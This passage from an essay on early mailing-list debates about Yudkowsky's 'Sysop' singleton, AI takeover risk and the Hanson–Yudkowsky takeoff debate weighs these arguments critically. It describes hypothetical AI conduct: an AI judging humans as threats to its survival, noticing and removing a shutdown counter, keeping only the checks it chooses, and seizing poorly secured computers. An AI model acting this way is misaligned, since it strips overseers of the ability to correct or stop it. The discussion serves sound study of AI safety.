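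The decentralist view has no good reply to the torture argument. Markets protect people who own something and can take their business elsewhere, but the victims in a sealed polis own nothing and can't leave. The encapsulation that protects a program from thieves would also stop anyone from rescuing them. A decentralist can say that a power able to prevent all such cruelty would be worse than the cruelty, because it would have to be able to look inside every computer.

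### How many cards are in the deck?

Nobody on the list put figures on the aggressor argument, but an example with invented figures shows what the argument depends on. The example assumes that each new superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, and compares a world where nothing stops aggressors with one where the existing powers stop 99 out of every 100.

| Superintelligences created | Chance of no successful aggressor if nobody stops them | Chance if the others stop 99 per cent |
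| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% |

By comparison, one Sysop with a 10 per cent chance of turning out badly would give a 90 per cent chance of safety, however long the future lasts. That is about as good as ten unpoliced AIs, much better than 500 unpoliced AIs, and slightly worse than 500 that police one another well. If the Sysop has only the 30 per cent chance of success that Yudkowsky gave it in March 2000, even a hundred unpoliced AIs would be safer.

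This comparison favours many AIs because it uses a lower failure rate for their designers than for the Sysop's. If the Sysop's designers fail 10 per cent of the time, other designers probably fail at least as often. At that rate, the chance of avoiding an aggressor falls to 35 per cent after ten unpoliced AIs. If all designers are equally reliable and nobody polices the AIs, building one is always safer than building several. Policing could make up the difference. If the other AIs stopped 99 per cent of failures, the world would still have about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding an aggressor after a hundred AIs with a 10 per cent failure rate, about the same as with a single Sysop.

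But the first superintelligence has no others to stop it. If it can overpower the world before a second one exists, the world already depends on a single AI being friendly, as it would under the Sysop, and every later AI only adds to the risk. Having AIs police each other helps only if several become dangerous at about the same time, so whether it would help depends on how fast and how local the takeoff is.

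The table also treats the draws as independent and one successful attack as fatal. Copies of the same AI would share its flaws, so a hundred copies might amount to a single draw. That lowers the risk that at least one is bad, but it also means that if one copy attacks, the rest may join in. An attack that did great damage might still leave survivors with a chance to build better defences, and much of the later argument on the list was about whether to count on that.

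Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to the projects building AI. *Creating Friendly AI* considers a future with so much computing power that a project could win the race by skipping the work on Friendliness. He wrote that humanity might get through that with ten leading AI projects, but not with a hundred.

### Would power corrupt it?

Den Otter asked the list to imagine a government that put a chip in everybody's head to stop people from harming one another. Most members would have been outraged, and he asked why the same thing was acceptable when a superintelligence did it.

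Yudkowsky answered that the distrust of government was sound but came from experience with humans, who had "evolved to be corruptible". He reasoned that people who used a high position to help themselves and their relatives left more descendants, and that an AI, without such ancestry, would have no hidden urge to favour itself. *Creating Friendly AI* concludes that a Transition Guide has no good reason not to race to the greatest power it can get. It adds that this conclusion depends strictly on the claim that power can corrupt only humans, and that the AI must be able to reconsider the question.

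Den Otter had a better objection than the chip. He argued that an AI needs to survive to achieve almost anything, and that survival requires control over its surroundings, which other intelligent beings reduce. It could therefore reason that humans are threats, without having any evolved instincts. Yudkowsky accepted that survival might be useful for nearly every goal, but replied that an AI whose purpose was to give humans as much freedom as possible would defeat that purpose by killing them. He said this would make as little sense as an operating system shutting down all its programs because it cannot trust them.

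His reply works if the AI has that purpose. If its purpose is slightly different, den Otter's logic holds, and an AI with no lust for power could still remove people who were in its way. The argument from evolution therefore addresses the danger of corruption but not the danger of a mistaken goal, which is why Yudkowsky spent most of a very long document on how to give an AI the right goals.

The argument also assumes that programmers design the mind. *Creating Friendly AI* concedes that Friendliness would be somewhat harder to achieve in an AI produced by directed evolution, where the programmers select among variants. Modern language models instead learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and could pick up human attitudes to power from it without having evolved.

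### Who would monitor the Sysop?

Den Otter asked this question in March 2000. Yudkowsky replied that he had considered giving the programmers an override but decided against it, because the anxiety it would cause in society outweighed the danger of not having one. He seems to have meant that people would fear whoever held the override. He said the builders would have to get the AI right the first time, by which he meant designing it to tolerate mistakes.

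He thought the danger would be brief. He believed that an AI that did not turn on people in its first few hours never would, because by then it would have worked through every argument that bears on its basic goals. Den Otter pointed out that a few hours might be thousands or millions of years of thinking for such a mind, enough time to change beyond recognition, and that the longer anything exists, the more chances it has to go wrong. In the comparison with a deck of cards, the Sysop counts as one draw only if its goals settle. If they can drift, each year is another draw, and no rival is left to correct the Sysop.

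By 2001 Yudkowsky had added a safeguard for the period while the AI was still developing, which he called a controlled ascent. A counter would record how many improvements the AI had made to itself since the programmers last checked on it. In his example, the AI would have a goal of stopping at 50,000 and calling the programmers. If it kept going, another goal would make it save its state and shut down at 51,000. If it was still running at 51,050, simple code would shut it down regardless of its goals. He recommended a basic version for every self-improving program because it was easy to write and showed that a project had at least thought about the danger.

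The shutdown mechanism would stop working as the AI matured. An AI that understood its own code would notice the mechanism and could remove it, so beyond some point any safeguard would need the AI's agreement. He also wanted the ascent to be fast, so that careful projects would not lose to careless ones. By the time an AI was ready to run the solar system, it would be subject only to the checks it had chosen to keep.

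Jim Fehlinger, another list member, doubted that the Sysop could relax even then, since its clients might conspire against it and it would need to out-think any group of them. He also asked what would happen if it changed in some unforeseen way over an eternity, and whether people could leave. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would program an AI to be a Sysop forever. He described a Sysop as a Friendly superintelligence that had decided the role did the most good and would give it up if it no longer did. People could then depart in their own lifeboats. This reply covers a Sysop that fails while its values stay good, but Fehlinger had asked about one whose values had changed.

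### Liberty and the error message

Yudkowsky had told Gordon Worley that everybody would own and control their own computing matter through the Sysop API. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Worley (2001) objected that his own nanobots would build his computer, but the Sysop would still restrict what he could do with it.

Yudkowsky's standing challenge to people who felt this way was to name one concrete thing they ought to be able to do that a Sysop would forbid. An intangible such as having the nanobots "fully under my control" did not count. The challenge is hard to meet because most of what a Sysop would forbid is violence, and few people want to defend a right to that. But it leaves out some of what people value in liberty. A tenant whose landlord lets him do everything he wants today is still worse off than an owner, because the landlord can change the rules.

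In August 2001, a list member who wrote as "Reason" put the problem more precisely. He asked how the Sysop would deal with a group that used its freedom to dismantle the Sysop and set up a tyranny. If the Sysop stopped them, he argued, it was using force, and the society was not really free. Brian Atkins, the Institute's co-founder, replied that the only coercion came from the people who tried to coerce others. He added that people could still get rid of the Sysop, but only by convincing it that this was the most Friendly thing to do. Voters have much more power over a government, because the government does not get to judge whether their reasons are good enough.

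### Sandberg and the enlightened despot

The most substantial criticism came the same day, 3 August 2001, after Atkins asked the list what stable outcome there could be apart from a Sysop or "total death". He argued that a single "Blight" (the malevolent superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels) would be enough to wipe everyone out, and that the danger would grow as people became more powerful.

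Anders Sandberg, a researcher in Stockholm, replied under the heading *Sysops and enlightened despots*. He thought the Sysop, like every enlightened despot, would need accurate information about everybody's preferences and be unable to get it. This is Hayek's argument against central planning, applied to a superintelligent planner. A computer powerful enough to collect the information would not solve the problem, because the people it ruled would have powerful computers too. The Sysop would have to either hold everyone back or keep growing to stay ahead of them, in which case society would end up inside a system that spent most of its resources watching itself. Two years earlier, Sandberg had also noted that a ruler with a mind as complex as the whole society would find its own mind just as hard to regulate.

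Atkins answered that the Sysop would work like the US Constitution, preventing certain things without limiting what people built on top of it. Atkins also thought the Sysop would need to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being it looked after. Once it had studied a new thing, it would remember the result, and as society spread, it could send copies of itself to each new place. Monitoring would then be a steady overhead, like electricity or government.

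Part of this is a good answer to Sandberg. Unlike a planner, who has to know what everyone wants, a guard needs to know only when someone attacks. An access rule can be easy to enforce even when the people under it are very complicated, which was the attraction of capability security. But the answer is poor when applied to the torture argument. To find out whether a program contains a suffering person, and whether that person agreed to be there, the Sysop would have to understand in depth the programs on every computer in the solar system. Yudkowsky's argument for preferring the Sysop to a world of strong defences therefore requires the Sysop to have the knowledge that Sandberg thought it could not have.

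The comparison with a constitution is also weaker than Atkins suggested. The US Constitution restrains people because courts, legislators, soldiers and voters can all resist someone who breaks it, and citizens can amend it without the consent of the body they want to restrain. A Sysop would interpret its own rules, enforce them and decide when to change them.

Sandberg's other points were about threats that nobody can foresee. Some questions can't be settled by any computation in a finite time, and he thought that some dangers would be of this kind. The Sysop would have to let them through or confine people to the small set of activities it could prove safe. Atkins replied that it could simulate anything smaller than itself. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since a simulation may run for ever without producing a result. A Sysop that blocked attacks as they began, without trying to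 predict them all, would avoid much of the problem, but it would be vulnerable to the instantly devastating weapons that had made it seem necessary.

Sandberg also worried that the Sysop might meet something fatal while looking for threats. If it had kept people close together under its protection, they would die with it, though some might have survived if they had been more dispersed and had more freedom. Atkins replied that the Sysop would certainly warn everyone it could. A warning would help if the danger were slow, but if it were sudden, people who had never depended on the Sysop would be better off.

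### What the critics offered instead

Atkins kept asking for a better plan, and the critics had trouble giving one. Sandberg suggested a "selforganised critical state", a term from physics. The standard example is a pile of sand to which someone slowly adds grains. Slides of every size happen, and the pile keeps rebuilding itself. Similarly, he expected disasters to happen and countermeasures to emerge while society as a whole kept growing and changing. He admitted that the idea was messy and hard to analyse. It also has a more specific weakness, because slides occasionally run through the whole pile. Atkins called this sort of plan gambling. He did not believe that surviving the nuclear age so far was much evidence of how six billion people with far greater powers would fare.

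Alex Bokov had suggested something closer to the decentralist view in September 2000. His EarthWeb was a network of humans who would think together with the help of computers. Bokov agreed that it would be less capable than Yudkowsky's AI, but argued that it would be easier to achieve, would be friendly to human goals by definition, and might be enough to prevent a runaway disaster.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, granted that a network like the EarthWeb would be more capable than any human, since it could be faster and know far more. But he argued that it would fall short of superintelligence because each thought would still have to fit inside one human mind. This is effectively his reply to Miller and Drexler's civilisation in a box. He thought that no number of human-sized thoughts would solve some problems, a claim neither side could test. He also denied that the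 EarthWeb would be benevolent by definition, since groups of people are only sometimes benevolent.

Yudkowsky said that the main obstacle was cooperation, or "enforcement", rather than intelligence, in a passage quoted in Leitl (2000), *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*. The transhumanists of the 1980s had found ways to defend the world against hostile replicators, but Drexler's active shields would need many parties to cooperate. The Singularitarians of the 1990s proposed to bypass the whole problem with a superintelligence, which would need nobody's agreement.

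Eugene Leitl, the Sysop's most hostile critic, replied that people would merely exchange a death by a thousand cuts for the maw of a monster. He asked how anyone could predict the behaviour of a mind growing by many orders of magnitude, and how its parts would stay in agreement when they were light-hours apart. Yudkowsky said he no more needed formal predictions than he needed a formal definition of a skyscraper to tell one from a hut. He expected distant parts of the AI to share their goals for the same reason they would share the laws of arithmetic. But a machine's goals, unlike the laws of arithmetic, depend on how it is built and have to be preserved through every copy and revision.

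Leitl and Yudkowsky were still arguing in June 2002. Leitl wanted to block the development of self-improving AI while researchers worked on uploading. Yudkowsky repeatedly asked how, and predicted that an attempt to slow development would slow universities before companies and democracies before rogue states. Leitl said that he had no specific scenario. Yudkowsky took this as a win, and a vague plan is indeed hard to compare with a detailed one. But nearly all the detail in the Sysop Scenario was about the outcome. Yudkowsky had only a design theory for the AI that would bring it about, and he put the chance that anyone could build it at 10 to 70 per cent.

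### How much of the Sysop was a commitment?

*Creating Friendly AI* treats the Sysop as "subgoal content", meaning that the AI would become a Sysop only as a way to achieve another goal. If someone showed that neither aggressors nor torture were a real problem, or that a Sysop wouldn't help, a Friendly AI would have no reason to become one. So according to the paper, the Institute had not decided to put one machine in charge of everything, though a reader of the list could easily have concluded that it had.

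Yudkowsky treated the decentralists' own slogans, "no one entity can be trusted with power" and "it is unsafe to put all your eggs in one basket", as factual claims. If they were true, he wrote, a Friendly AI would see this and set up many independent civilisations. In the same document he described a world in which Friendly AIs of roughly human ability hold ordinary jobs, and wrote that their presence would calm things down considerably even without a Sysop. Such an AI might work on defences against hostile nanotechnology and refuse to develop weapons.

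The scenario even included private property. Footnote 92 discusses a problem from *Engines of Creation*: people who can copy themselves could multiply until everybody was poor. If the Sysop redivided the solar system for every newcomer, this might take three seconds. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the available matter once, among the six billion people alive at the Singularity, and tracking property after that. Anyone who created a new person would have to give them at least a minimum share, enough to live and think at full speed. Like Drexler and Miller's processor auction, the rule makes owners use their own resources to support their copies, but the two camps disagreed about who should guard the record of ownership.

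These concessions put a lot of trust in the AI's judgement. Sandberg's objections would count only if the machine found them convincing, and by then it would be able to act on its own view. Jeff Bone made a similar point on SL4, a mailing list for people who took the Singularity seriously. Atkins had written there that the Institute was not building a Sysop but a mind with a low risk of unfriendliness, and that if this mind stayed Friendly, it would not turn itself into something "not worth the risks". Bone called this tautological. He also doubted that anyone could define the best possible universe to everyone's satisfaction, since people trade safety against liberty differently. He still supported the Institute as the best attempt available.

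### "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked"

The Institute began dropping the word "Sysop" before its founders stopped defending the idea. Atkins mentioned in August 2001 that it had removed almost every reference to the Sysop from its website months earlier and now preferred "Transition Guide". On 6 December, after another list member compared life under a Sysop to court politics, Yudkowsky told the Extropians to "consider the Sysop Scenario junked".

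He said that he could not explain it to a substantial minority of people, including senior Extropians, not that anyone had refuted it. He thought something in the human brain made people see the Sysop as an enormous tribal chief who hands out favours and enjoys meddling, much as they see shapes in an optical illusion. That may be a fair account of the complaint about court politics, but it doesn't fit the objections of Sandberg, who argued that even a kind despot would fail for lack of information, or Bone, who was worried about circular reasoning.

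In a message originally written for SL4, which he forwarded to the list minutes later, Yudkowsky now described the Sysop as a prediction about what a Friendly AI might do, and he left the decision to the AI. He still thought the idea was useful because it showed that the problem of war between superhuman beings had at least one solution. He also still maintained that a superintelligence's motives could be as solid and impartial as physical law. Worley had by then proposed a "Unix Scenario", in which rules with no mind behind them would keep people from harming one another. Yudkowsky agreed that people would find this less frightening but thought it less plausible.

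In a 2002 argument with Yudkowsky, Leitl held that absolute enforcement was evil whoever did it, partly because a fixed set of rules would stop a society from adapting. Yudkowsky saw no moral difference between a law against slavery and a physical world in which slavery did not work, except that the law caused more fear and pain. But he said it would be entirely evil for an AI to reach into people's minds and remove bad intentions. He also denied that the rules would stay fixed, because the AI would learn the process by which people revise their moral views and would give its programmers' opinions no special place. He later tried to specify such a process as Coherent Extrapolated Volition.

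He also told Leitl that a Friendly AI might turn out to be inferior, equal or superior to the agents around it, and that it was not necessarily a singleton. But a team that built a self-improving AI had to build one that could serve as a singleton if necessary, so this retreat changed little for the builders. They could drop the Sysop from their plans and website, but they would still have to make an AI that was safe even if nobody could stop it.

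## Could one AI project outgrow the rest of the world?

The builders of a self-improving AI have to get it right on their own only if nobody outside the project could stop it. The AI would have to get far ahead of every other AI, firm and government to be unstoppable. Whether it could depends on how fast AI improves, whether the improvements stay inside one project, and whether a lead in capability gives the leader control over anyone else. People on both sides often failed to separate these questions and argued as though the speed of improvement answered the other two.

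An AI takeoff can be fast without being local, that is, without one project pulling far ahead of the rest. A project could also lead for years without being in control, if it still had to buy its chips and electricity from people who could refuse to sell.

### The demand for an economic model

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) spent much of that September's discussion trying to establish what Vinge meant by a fast transition. Vinge had suggested that progress would speed up because machines can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson read this as a claim that progress rises with processor speed and compared it with the history of economic growth. Growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years, although human brains had not become faster. It had changed little over the past century, even though computers had become vastly faster.

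Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still be too small a share of the world's thinking power to matter. If they kept improving, he said, they would have more of it than human brains within a few decades, and might eventually have billions of times more. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument, but said that if total computing power was what counted and it kept growing at its current rate, growth would have a doubling time of about two years. He wasn't sure that was fast enough for Vinge. He added that the world had always had more new ideas than it could put into practice.

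Vinge preferred scenarios to a model. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", apparently meaning that superhuman intelligence would emerge from great numbers of small networked processors. This takeoff would be extremely fast but not obviously local. He thought the second most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because engineers would never learn to manage complex software.

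Hanson then focused on Yudkowsky and asked which other growth processes he would accept as evidence, suggesting evolution, animal learning, the growth of cities and progress in AI research, among others. Yudkowsky had already said that battles between analogies were basically unresolvable and that people needed to argue about the design of a specific AI.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what to measure. Yudkowsky said he neither knew nor cared about world economic growth, because he was predicting a concrete event, the creation of a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power. Hanson objected that "times human power" was unclear, since machines already beat people by such margins at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn from solving real problems. This measure would miss an AI that its owners kept secret, because such an AI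 would earn nothing until it acted. But Yudkowsky offered no other measure, and without one nobody could check a claim that something would happen "rapidly".

### Doubling at ever shorter intervals

The closest thing to a calculation Hanson could find was on one of Yudkowsky's web pages. In it, researchers of constant ability double the speed of computers every two years. If the researchers are themselves computers, the first doubling still takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ...), at which point computing power becomes infinite.

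Hanson doubted that more thinking shortens doubling times in proportion. The human population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match. He also thought nobody would expect that time to halve if there were twice as many hardware researchers next year.

The criticism of the formula is fair, but adding researchers isn't the same as speeding them up. New researchers partly duplicate the work of the old ones, whereas the same researchers running at twice the speed would do the same work in half the time, except for whatever had to wait for a factory or an experiment. So Hanson's evidence sets no firm limit on what faster minds could do. It does show that the simple version of the argument needs a correction, though nobody knew how large it should be.

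Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument, and agreed that the scenario was implausible as it stood. He thought it was too slow, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Given a computer as powerful as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he thought he could build an intelligence with superhuman technological abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

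### A few big insights or many small ones?

One team is more likely to pull ahead if progress comes from a few large discoveries, because it might make the next one when its rivals don't. Yudkowsky described the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". His examples were HEARSAY II (a program for understanding speech), David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, Copycat (a program that makes analogies) and Lenat's EURISKO.

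Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, they would fit on one short page, and anyone who understood it would be nearly as good at AI as anyone else. Since this was far from true, he argued, most of the skill had to lie in small insights that take years to collect. Lenat himself had drawn that lesson from EURISKO. He thought researchers had found most of the big wins, and had moved on to Cyc, a project to collect enormous numbers of small pieces of knowledge.

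Yudkowsky answered the challenge by summarising each of his five examples in a sentence. Neural networks, for instance, use many small trainable elements to capture a pattern, instead of having a programmer write it out. He noted that the central idea of general relativity also fits into two sentences, though understanding it takes years. He thought Lenat was wrong, because Cyc had failed at all its major goals.

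The example from physics supports Hanson about as much as Yudkowsky. It shows that a single great insight can exist, but also that it is of little use without the many smaller ones around it, which every physicist had access to. If AI is similar, a team with a brilliant idea still depends on a large body of common knowledge, and others who share that knowledge can soon follow.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what prehistory implied for AI. Yudkowsky pointed to the sharp rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. Hanson replied that such breakthroughs had changed the possible rate of growth, not the amount of anything. The number of Cro-Magnons did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years, so Hanson argued that history gave little support to "AI gods in a few weeks". Yudkowsky answered that evolution had made people smarter, but that smarter people had not then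 made themselves smarter still. He thought an AI that worked on its own intelligence would create that feedback. Hanson thought cultures already had it, since they can change what adults teach the young.

### Does self-improvement have to be "flat or sharp"?

Hanson then turned Yudkowsky's argument into equations. In them, an AI has computing power, a degree of optimisation (the speed and compactness of its code) and intelligence. It can work to improve any of these, and its success depends on how much it has of all three. Yudkowsky accepted the equations with minor changes. He expected the AI to be unable to design better chips until late in the process, so its early growth would have to come from better software on fixed hardware.

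Yudkowsky then claimed that when the rate of improvement depends on the level already reached, any reasonable equation gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp", because either each gain makes the next one possible or the gains dwindle. In an exchange Yudkowsky quoted, Hanson objected that this leaves out many possibilities. Growth is slower than exponential if returns diminish and faster if they increase, but even in the faster case it may be very slow for a long time. Hanson noted that even Yudkowsky's preferred explosive equation could take centuries to produce much growth, depending on its constants.

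Hanson also described a mechanism that would slow the AI down. The AI has a list of ideas for improving itself and starts with the most promising. As it improves, it can test and apply each idea faster. But it has already used up the easy ones, so it has to try more ideas before one works, and each takes more effort. Hanson asked why the AI's ability should grow faster than the difficulty of the problems, and said that this had not happened in computer hardware.

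Yudkowsky welcomed this argument and agreed that it described what happens at any one level of intelligence. He asked Hanson to imagine that all the world's physicists had the same brainpower. They would not discover Newtonian gravity until all of them were Newtons, and would then be stuck until all of them were Einsteins. Human science moves steadily, he argued, because it mixes ordinary researchers with the occasional genius, but an AI is a single mind and would advance in spurts. He cared most about whether the intelligence gained in one spurt would be enough for the AI to reach the next level. If the AI failed after a few tries, it would stay at that level until humans improved it.

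Yudkowsky added that the AI would write a new list of ideas at each new level. Hanson replied that people and firms also think of new ideas as they learn, and this has rarely led to growth faster than exponential. He asked for an argument that AI would be different. Yudkowsky had mainly claimed that the AI would redesign the mind producing the ideas as well as the list itself.

The Newton example assumes that there is one AI. Yudkowsky's own reasoning implies that a population of AIs with different designs and abilities should progress more steadily than one mind, as human scientists do. The decentralists expected such a population, so his argument for sudden jumps partly assumes the single AI that the one-system view predicts.

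### What the returns have to be

A single equation covers the cases that Hanson distinguished:

dI/dt = cI^r

*I* is the AI's intelligence, measured by how much improvement it can produce. The left side is the rate at which *I* grows, *c* sets the overall pace, and *r* describes the returns on using intelligence to produce more intelligence. If *r* is 1, an AI that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast in absolute terms, so it doubles at regular intervals. Doublings take longer and longer if *r* is below 1, and get shorter if it is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before.

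Suppose the first doubling takes a year in every case:

| *r* | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time to grow about 1,000-fold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 75 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.2, 10.4, 9.7 | 7.5 years |
| 2 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 2 years |

With *r* at 0.5, the AI keeps improving without an intelligence explosion, so Yudkowsky's claim that a curve must be flat or sharp is mathematically false. With any *r* above 1, the equation gives infinite intelligence at a definite date, about 15 years away if *r* is 1.1 and two years away if *r* is 2. Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then, but it might fail only after the AI has far surpassed humans.

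Yudkowsky did not believe in any such equation himself. He offered to bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow the one he had used, which he said only showed the flaws in other people's analogies. He also expected a run to either finish within hours or stall for centuries. A machine's speed and abilities would differ from a human's in so many ways that it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if its improvement looked slow and steady on a human timescale. This argument is more plausible for one program left to itself than for a research project. If the program has to wait for people to build computers and carry out experiments, slow and steady improvement would be a result of those delays rather than a coincidence.

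In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky made returns on reinvested intelligence the central question. He asked how much extra mental work an AI gets from more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and how much further improvement that work can produce. Part of his evidence was that natural selection kept enlarging our ancestors' brains over millions of years, which suggests that the benefits of a better brain did not run out quickly. He proposed that each side write down its return curves and say which ones are inconsistent with history, which was close to what Hanson had asked of him in 1998.

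Evolution gives only indirect evidence about *r*. Larger brains required more food and made births more dangerous, whereas an AI project needs chips, electricity and researchers' time. The equation has no separate term for those resources. If finding better algorithms takes ten times as many experiments and the number of computers is fixed, a cleverer AI may improve no faster than its predecessor. An AI that can also build chips and power stations has a higher *r* than one that can only rewrite its code.

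The equation also doesn't show who gets the gains. *I* could be the intelligence of one secret project or of a whole industry whose members copy each other.

### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in November 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. ("Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden explosion in ability.) They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its effects would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. According to Hanson, they disagreed mainly about how likely it was that a single AI written by programmers would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above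 10 per cent.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that are useful for improving one another and to keep the best ones to itself. Once its costs were low enough, it would suddenly expand and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Yudkowsky answered that the tools would have to be an invention on the scale of animal or human brains. He thought even an invention on the scale of farming would not be enough.

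The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, including at designing computers. He led a skilled team that worked on this for years and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start in tools that improve tools were enough to take over the world, Engelbart's team should have had some chance. Instead, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a glimpse of modern software would have saved the project, because building useful tools also takes thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

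Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". His reply, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", objected that Engelbart's tools helped people think but left their brains unchanged, which soon limited further improvement. An AI could work on the part that does the thinking. This explains why Engelbart's team didn't go through runaway self-improvement, but Hanson was also making a point about who benefits from an invention. The rest of the computer industry took up Engelbart's ideas, and having them first gave him no lasting lead.

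### Brains as a precedent

Yudkowsky based his case on events much older than any economy. In his account, nothing in the universe accumulated improvements until the first molecule that could copy itself. Some of its copying errors produced better copiers, which were copied in turn, and this process amounted to a search. The nearby mountains greatly outweighed the molecule but weren't searching, and every living thing descends from the molecule. He thought an observer who extrapolated from the previous nine billion years would have called the idea of a squirrel insane.

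In later posts, Yudkowsky sorted the causes of such breaks. An "insight" is knowledge that makes many kinds of problems easier to solve. "Recursion" happens when the product of a search improves the search. Evolution produced human brains, but those brains did not redesign evolution or themselves. In "Surprised by Brains", he imagined two observers who have never seen intelligence arguing about what these new humans might do. The sceptic, whose only example is evolution, expects brains to speed things up modestly. The human takeover is Yudkowsky's best precedent, because a fairly small change in design left chimpanzees with no control over the outcome.

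He also thought he had a better reason than any trend to expect acceleration. The steady improvement of computer chips, he wrote, depended on human engineers who thought at a constant speed. If engineers thought a million times faster, progress ought to speed up, whatever the past trend. It is hard to disagree with that, but it doesn't show that all the fast engineers would work for the same project.

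The molecule and the human brain are relevant to concentration because in both cases the leader kept its advantage. Chimpanzees could not study human genes and copy the useful ones. Hanson agreed that the earliest great innovations had produced very unequal results, and that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Farming and industry had produced much less unequal results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. People could watch their neighbours farm, and rival manufacturers could buy a machine or hire away someone who knew how to build it.

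The best precedents for a takeover are contests in which the losers could not copy the winner. AI programs are easy to copy once somebody has them, though a company can hide them more easily than a farmer can hide a field. The evolution of human brains and the spread of farming are little guide to how long such a secret would last.

Hanson listed the conditions that would let one competitor pull far ahead. Leaders do better when earlier wins help with later ones, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when whoever comes first can easily seize a valuable resource. Shared standards, leaks and dependence on suppliers hold leaders back. Yudkowsky agreed with all of these and added several, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He also noted that an AI that took over the internet's poorly secured computers could then defend them against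 other AIs.

### Fast growth without a leader

Hanson did not expect slow change. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) suggested that existing trends might bring a much faster mode of economic growth in about a century and a half. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* modelled an economy in which computers gradually take over people's jobs and no machine redesigns itself. By March 2000, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) described his own work as basically a prediction of a "singularity" in the next century.

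He based this on the few occasions when growth had suddenly accelerated. In 2008 he dated them to the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. By his figures at the time, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. He expected another transition, probably within a century, that would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month.

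The rounded figures give a somewhat slower result. Farming growth was about 280 times faster than hunting growth, and industrial growth was about 60 times faster than farming growth. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by these factors gives a new doubling time of about three weeks to three months. That is still very fast, and the estimate rests on two changes in growth rate. Hanson conceded a quarter to a half chance that the pattern would not continue.

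Yudkowsky objected that grouping self-improving AI with brains, farming and industry assumed what the list was meant to prove, that AI would resemble the others. Hanson replied that every prediction uses some abstraction, and that thousands of economists had tested the ones he used on real growth. Yudkowsky had worked out his own abstractions and had no comparable record of applying them. This is a good reason to give Hanson's approach more weight when the new case is like the old ones. But in all the economists' cases, humans were in charge of innovation, which Yudkowsky expected to change.

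### Could a project supply itself?

A project that keeps its discoveries secret can still depend on the rest of the world for its growth. In "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky considered a group that gets molecular manufacturing first. Its factories could copy themselves from cheap raw materials, so the group would need few outside suppliers and could expand without waiting for the rest of the economy. If the number of factories doubled every day, a group ten days ahead would have about a thousand times as many as its rival.

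Hanson answered with "Dreams of Autarky", which he had first written in 1999. Autarky is economic self-sufficiency. He argued that real economies have become more and more interdependent, but futurists keep imagining small independent communities, perhaps because our ancestors lived in them. Space colonies are one example, though self-sufficient towns in Antarctica or under the sea would be easier to build, and hardly anyone tries. A factory that can make anything, including itself, would need complete automation as well as control over atoms. It would have to check the quality of its products, deal with its waste and recover from its mistakes. At present, the people who know how to do those things are scattered through thousands of firms.

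He raised the same objection about AI. Most software works only because people and other programs around it supply what it lacks. For one project to take over the world, progress in AI would have to depend almost entirely on advances that a small group could make by itself, and those advances would have to be enough for it to replace or overpower everybody else.

Hanson's strongest argument about concentration is that an AI project would depend on outside suppliers. The argument holds even if self-improvement is fast. A brilliant AI that needs a new generation of chips must wait for the chip factory, which can also sell to the AI's rivals. But this dependence protects the others only while the AI needs them. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would learn early on to make its own equipment, and if it succeeded, its suppliers could no longer constrain it. Whether one project could outgrow the rest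 of the world depends on how much hidden knowledge a modern supply chain contains and how quickly a very capable AI could rediscover it, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky could measure these in 2008.

### How a short delay becomes a large lead

Faster growth does increase concentration, though. If a rival follows the same path as the leader but lags by a time *L*, and capability doubles every *T*, the leader is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the rival. With a four-month lag, the leader is twice as capable if the doubling time is four months, and 16 times as capable if it is one month.

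| Doubling time | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 1 month behind | Rival 1 week behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 years | 1.02 times | 1.004 times | 1.001 times |
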